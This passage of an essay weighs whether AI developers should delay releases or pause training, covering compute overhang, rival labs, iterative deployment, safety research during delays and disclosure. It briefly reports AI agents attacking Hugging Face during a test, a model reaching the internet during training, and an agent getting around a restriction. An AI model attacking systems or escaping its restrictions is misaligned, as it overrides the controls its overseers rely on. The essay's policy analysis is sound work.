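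That matters most for the halt that starts latest. Gan places three quarters of the danger in the second half of the progress, which at full speed takes only the last three months. A halt just before that half would shorten it from three months to 2.2, but would first give safety researchers six extra months to prepare.

The restrictions on OpenAI's Astra model had a much weaker effect than a complete halt. After OpenAI tightened security for Astra on 7 August 2026, the computing power it used for RL experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. The computing power it used for RL experiments with other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the computing power for RL experiments, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

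OpenAI concluded that, under new controls, computing power will naturally go to other uses. Restricting one class of models therefore leaves few chips idle, but it may not slow the company much, particularly if researchers can later apply what they learn from other models to the restricted class. A pause on all training would slow research more but would also create more overhang.

Computing overhang, the buildup of unused computing power during a pause, is mainly an objection to a long pause across the industry. A pause by one company would leave most of the world's AI chips running. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A company that paused could also rent out its idle chips,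 since demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* in May 2026.

Critics have also questioned whether Altman acted on his own argument. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* argues that his plans to expand chip production would increase the computing power available for a fast takeoff. Chip production also depends partly on progress in AI, so if early successes attract investment in data centers, building AGI sooner could mean more chips at the time of the takeoff than Altman's argument assumes.

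Events since 2023 offer little support for Altman's argument. AI has advanced quickly, but progress has sped up instead of staying gradual, and developers still have no common limit on speed. Altman could reply that a later start would have led to even faster progress, but nobody can check that claim.

### Losing ground to a less careful company

A company that delays a product may lose customers to a competitor, leaving it with less money for its next model and less influence over industry practice and legislation. If the competitor is less careful, the delay could make the world more dangerous. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that slowdowns in general might leave everyone less safe if the "least cautious actors" caught up.

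The best recent example is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026 while Anthropic was still restricting Mythos Preview to selected partners. The UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. It seemed about as capable as Mythos, or slightly worse, at carrying out a whole attack. Anthropic's restraint kept its own model from attackers, but within weeks the public's protection also depended on OpenAI's safeguards.

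Even so, a careful company shouldn't always hurry to stay in front. Suppose a delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by *b* but makes it more likely, by *q*, that the less careful company takes the lead. If the chance of catastrophe is higher by *d* when that company leads, the delay is worthwhile when

*b* > *q* × *d*

To use invented numbers, if a delay makes a company 20 percentage points more likely to lose its lead, and a rival's lead would add five points to the risk, the delay has to reduce the risk by more than one point to be worthwhile. The case for staying in front is strong if the rival is reckless and weak if the two companies are about equally careful. A company is likely to overestimate how much risk its own rival would add.

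Ambitious researchers may leave a company that keeps pausing, but others leave because their company won't slow down. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary mentions Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The delays of 2025 and 2026 also did no visible commercial harm to OpenAI or Anthropic.

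### Benefits and lessons postponed

OpenAI usually argues against long waits by defending iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger models and learning from how people use each one. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and introduce regulation. It also expected broad access to produce more and better research and to decentralize power.

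A delay can also lead to deaths that the model would have helped prevent. In his September essay, Amodei recalled that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He supports slowing down even though he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

Delaying a model by six weeks may delay some cures by less than that. Anthropic notes that more intelligence cannot reveal in advance what a drug does over decades of use. Patients may lose little time if clinical trials set the pace, but they may lose the full six weeks if the missing step is a discovery the model could make on its first day.

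A developer that delays a release can also keep some of its benefits by giving limited access. In the first weeks of Anthropic's program for defenders, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, faster than the defenders could fix them. A general release at that point would have given attackers the same tool while many of the flaws were still unfixed.

Good evidence supports the argument about learning. OpenAI improved GPT-4 using answers that ChatGPT's users had flagged as false. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* also observes that companies often make meaningful improvements once the public can see a problem, and this pressure is missing when only staff use a model.

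But some of the most important lessons of 2026 did not require a release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and another of its models reached the internet during training. Public use is also a poor way to learn about rare catastrophes, because the developer learns only after the harm has happened. It works best for frequent, limited faults that a company can correct afterwards.

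Iterative deployment also requires time between releases. Hammond argues that human limitations used to create these gaps automatically, giving researchers time to study a new model, design better tests and adapt other systems to it. If developers release models every few weeks, society has little time to learn from one before the next arrives. So OpenAI's reasoning can support a wait of several months, although it is an argument against withholding models for years.

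### Making use of the time

People often defend delays as time for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats it as a real possibility that people will lose control of AI unless this research gets more time. Even if that is true, a delay helps only if researchers make progress during it, and a few more weeks would benefit only some kinds of safety work.

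Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted on thezvi, says he would want slower development to bring, among other things, better methods for looking inside models, stronger controls, investigations of individual incidents, experienced independent auditors and better preparation for biological threats. The table groups this and similar work by what limits it.

| Safety work | What it mainly needs | What a developer could show afterwards |
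|---|---|---|
| Retraining a model and adding safeguards | The newest model | Results of the same tests before and after, including on the version it will release |
| Investigating a model's misbehavior | The newest model and internal records | The cause, the correction and a repeated test |
| General alignment research | Researchers and computing power, often with existing models | Findings that also hold for the new model |
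| Repairing software that a model could attack | Time for other organizations to act | How many flaws they have repaired, not just how many the model found |
| Training auditors and preparing for emergencies | Months or years of practice | Completed audits and exercises |

A delay of a few weeks suits the first two rows best. It can't produce an experienced auditing profession, although each delay could give auditors some practice. Fixing software flaws can take longer than finding them, so a developer that waits only until it finishes its own tests may release too early.

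People disagree about how much alignment research needs the most capable models. Altman wrote in 2023 that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. In a forum discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*, several commenters doubted that the research needs larger models. If Amodei is right that today's models already give researchers plenty to study, researchers could do a lot during a training pause as long as they kept access to those models.

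New models can also do some of the research themselves. In an experiment published in April 2026, Anthropic studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers compared the weak model's performance with that of the strong model trained on correct answers, then measured how much of this gap each method closed. Two people closed about 23% in roughly a week. Claude agents working in parallel closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

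If such results become common, a short delay could achieve more than it would have in 2023. But agents that can do alignment research can usually do capability research too. This complicates any rule, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, that stops a company from using a new model to build its successor but allows safety work.

The way a developer divides its resources gives some indication of whether it is using a delay well. In one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint. For research done by AI, the share was about 12%. These figures don't measure the whole safety effort, because safety research often needs less computing power than frontier training, as IT之家 notes. It would be more useful to compare them with the same company's figures during a delay. If the safety share stays the same and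 nobody changes roles, the delay has probably not redirected much effort.

OpenAI has published some evidence of this kind. Between 20 July and 6 August, while it was restoring its training systems after the Hugging Face attack, most of the computing power for RL experiments with Astra-class models went to testing safety and security improvements. This suggests OpenAI used the time for its stated purpose, but it doesn't show that the improvements were sufficient. The agent that reached the internet in September got around a restriction after this work was done.

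A developer can make its claims easier to judge by writing down at the start what would end the delay. Anthropic says a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. For a release delay, the conditions might be that the final model passes certain tests and an outside group finds no serious weakness in its safeguards. If the developer sets only a date, it can release the model on that date without having fixed anything.

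At the end of the delay, the company should be able to show the original plan, the test results for each version and a list of the problems it did not solve. It should also account for its internal use of the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends disclosing a model's capabilities, how the company uses it, the safeguards and how that use is overseen. For a delayed model, the information about use should include how much the model contributed to its successor, since the delay did not prevent that part of the acceleration.

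Some of this information could help attackers or competitors, so Charnock and colleagues also consider private reports to regulators. Independent evaluators could check the parts that a company cannot publish. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in spring 2026. Developers can therefore allow such a check before a release.
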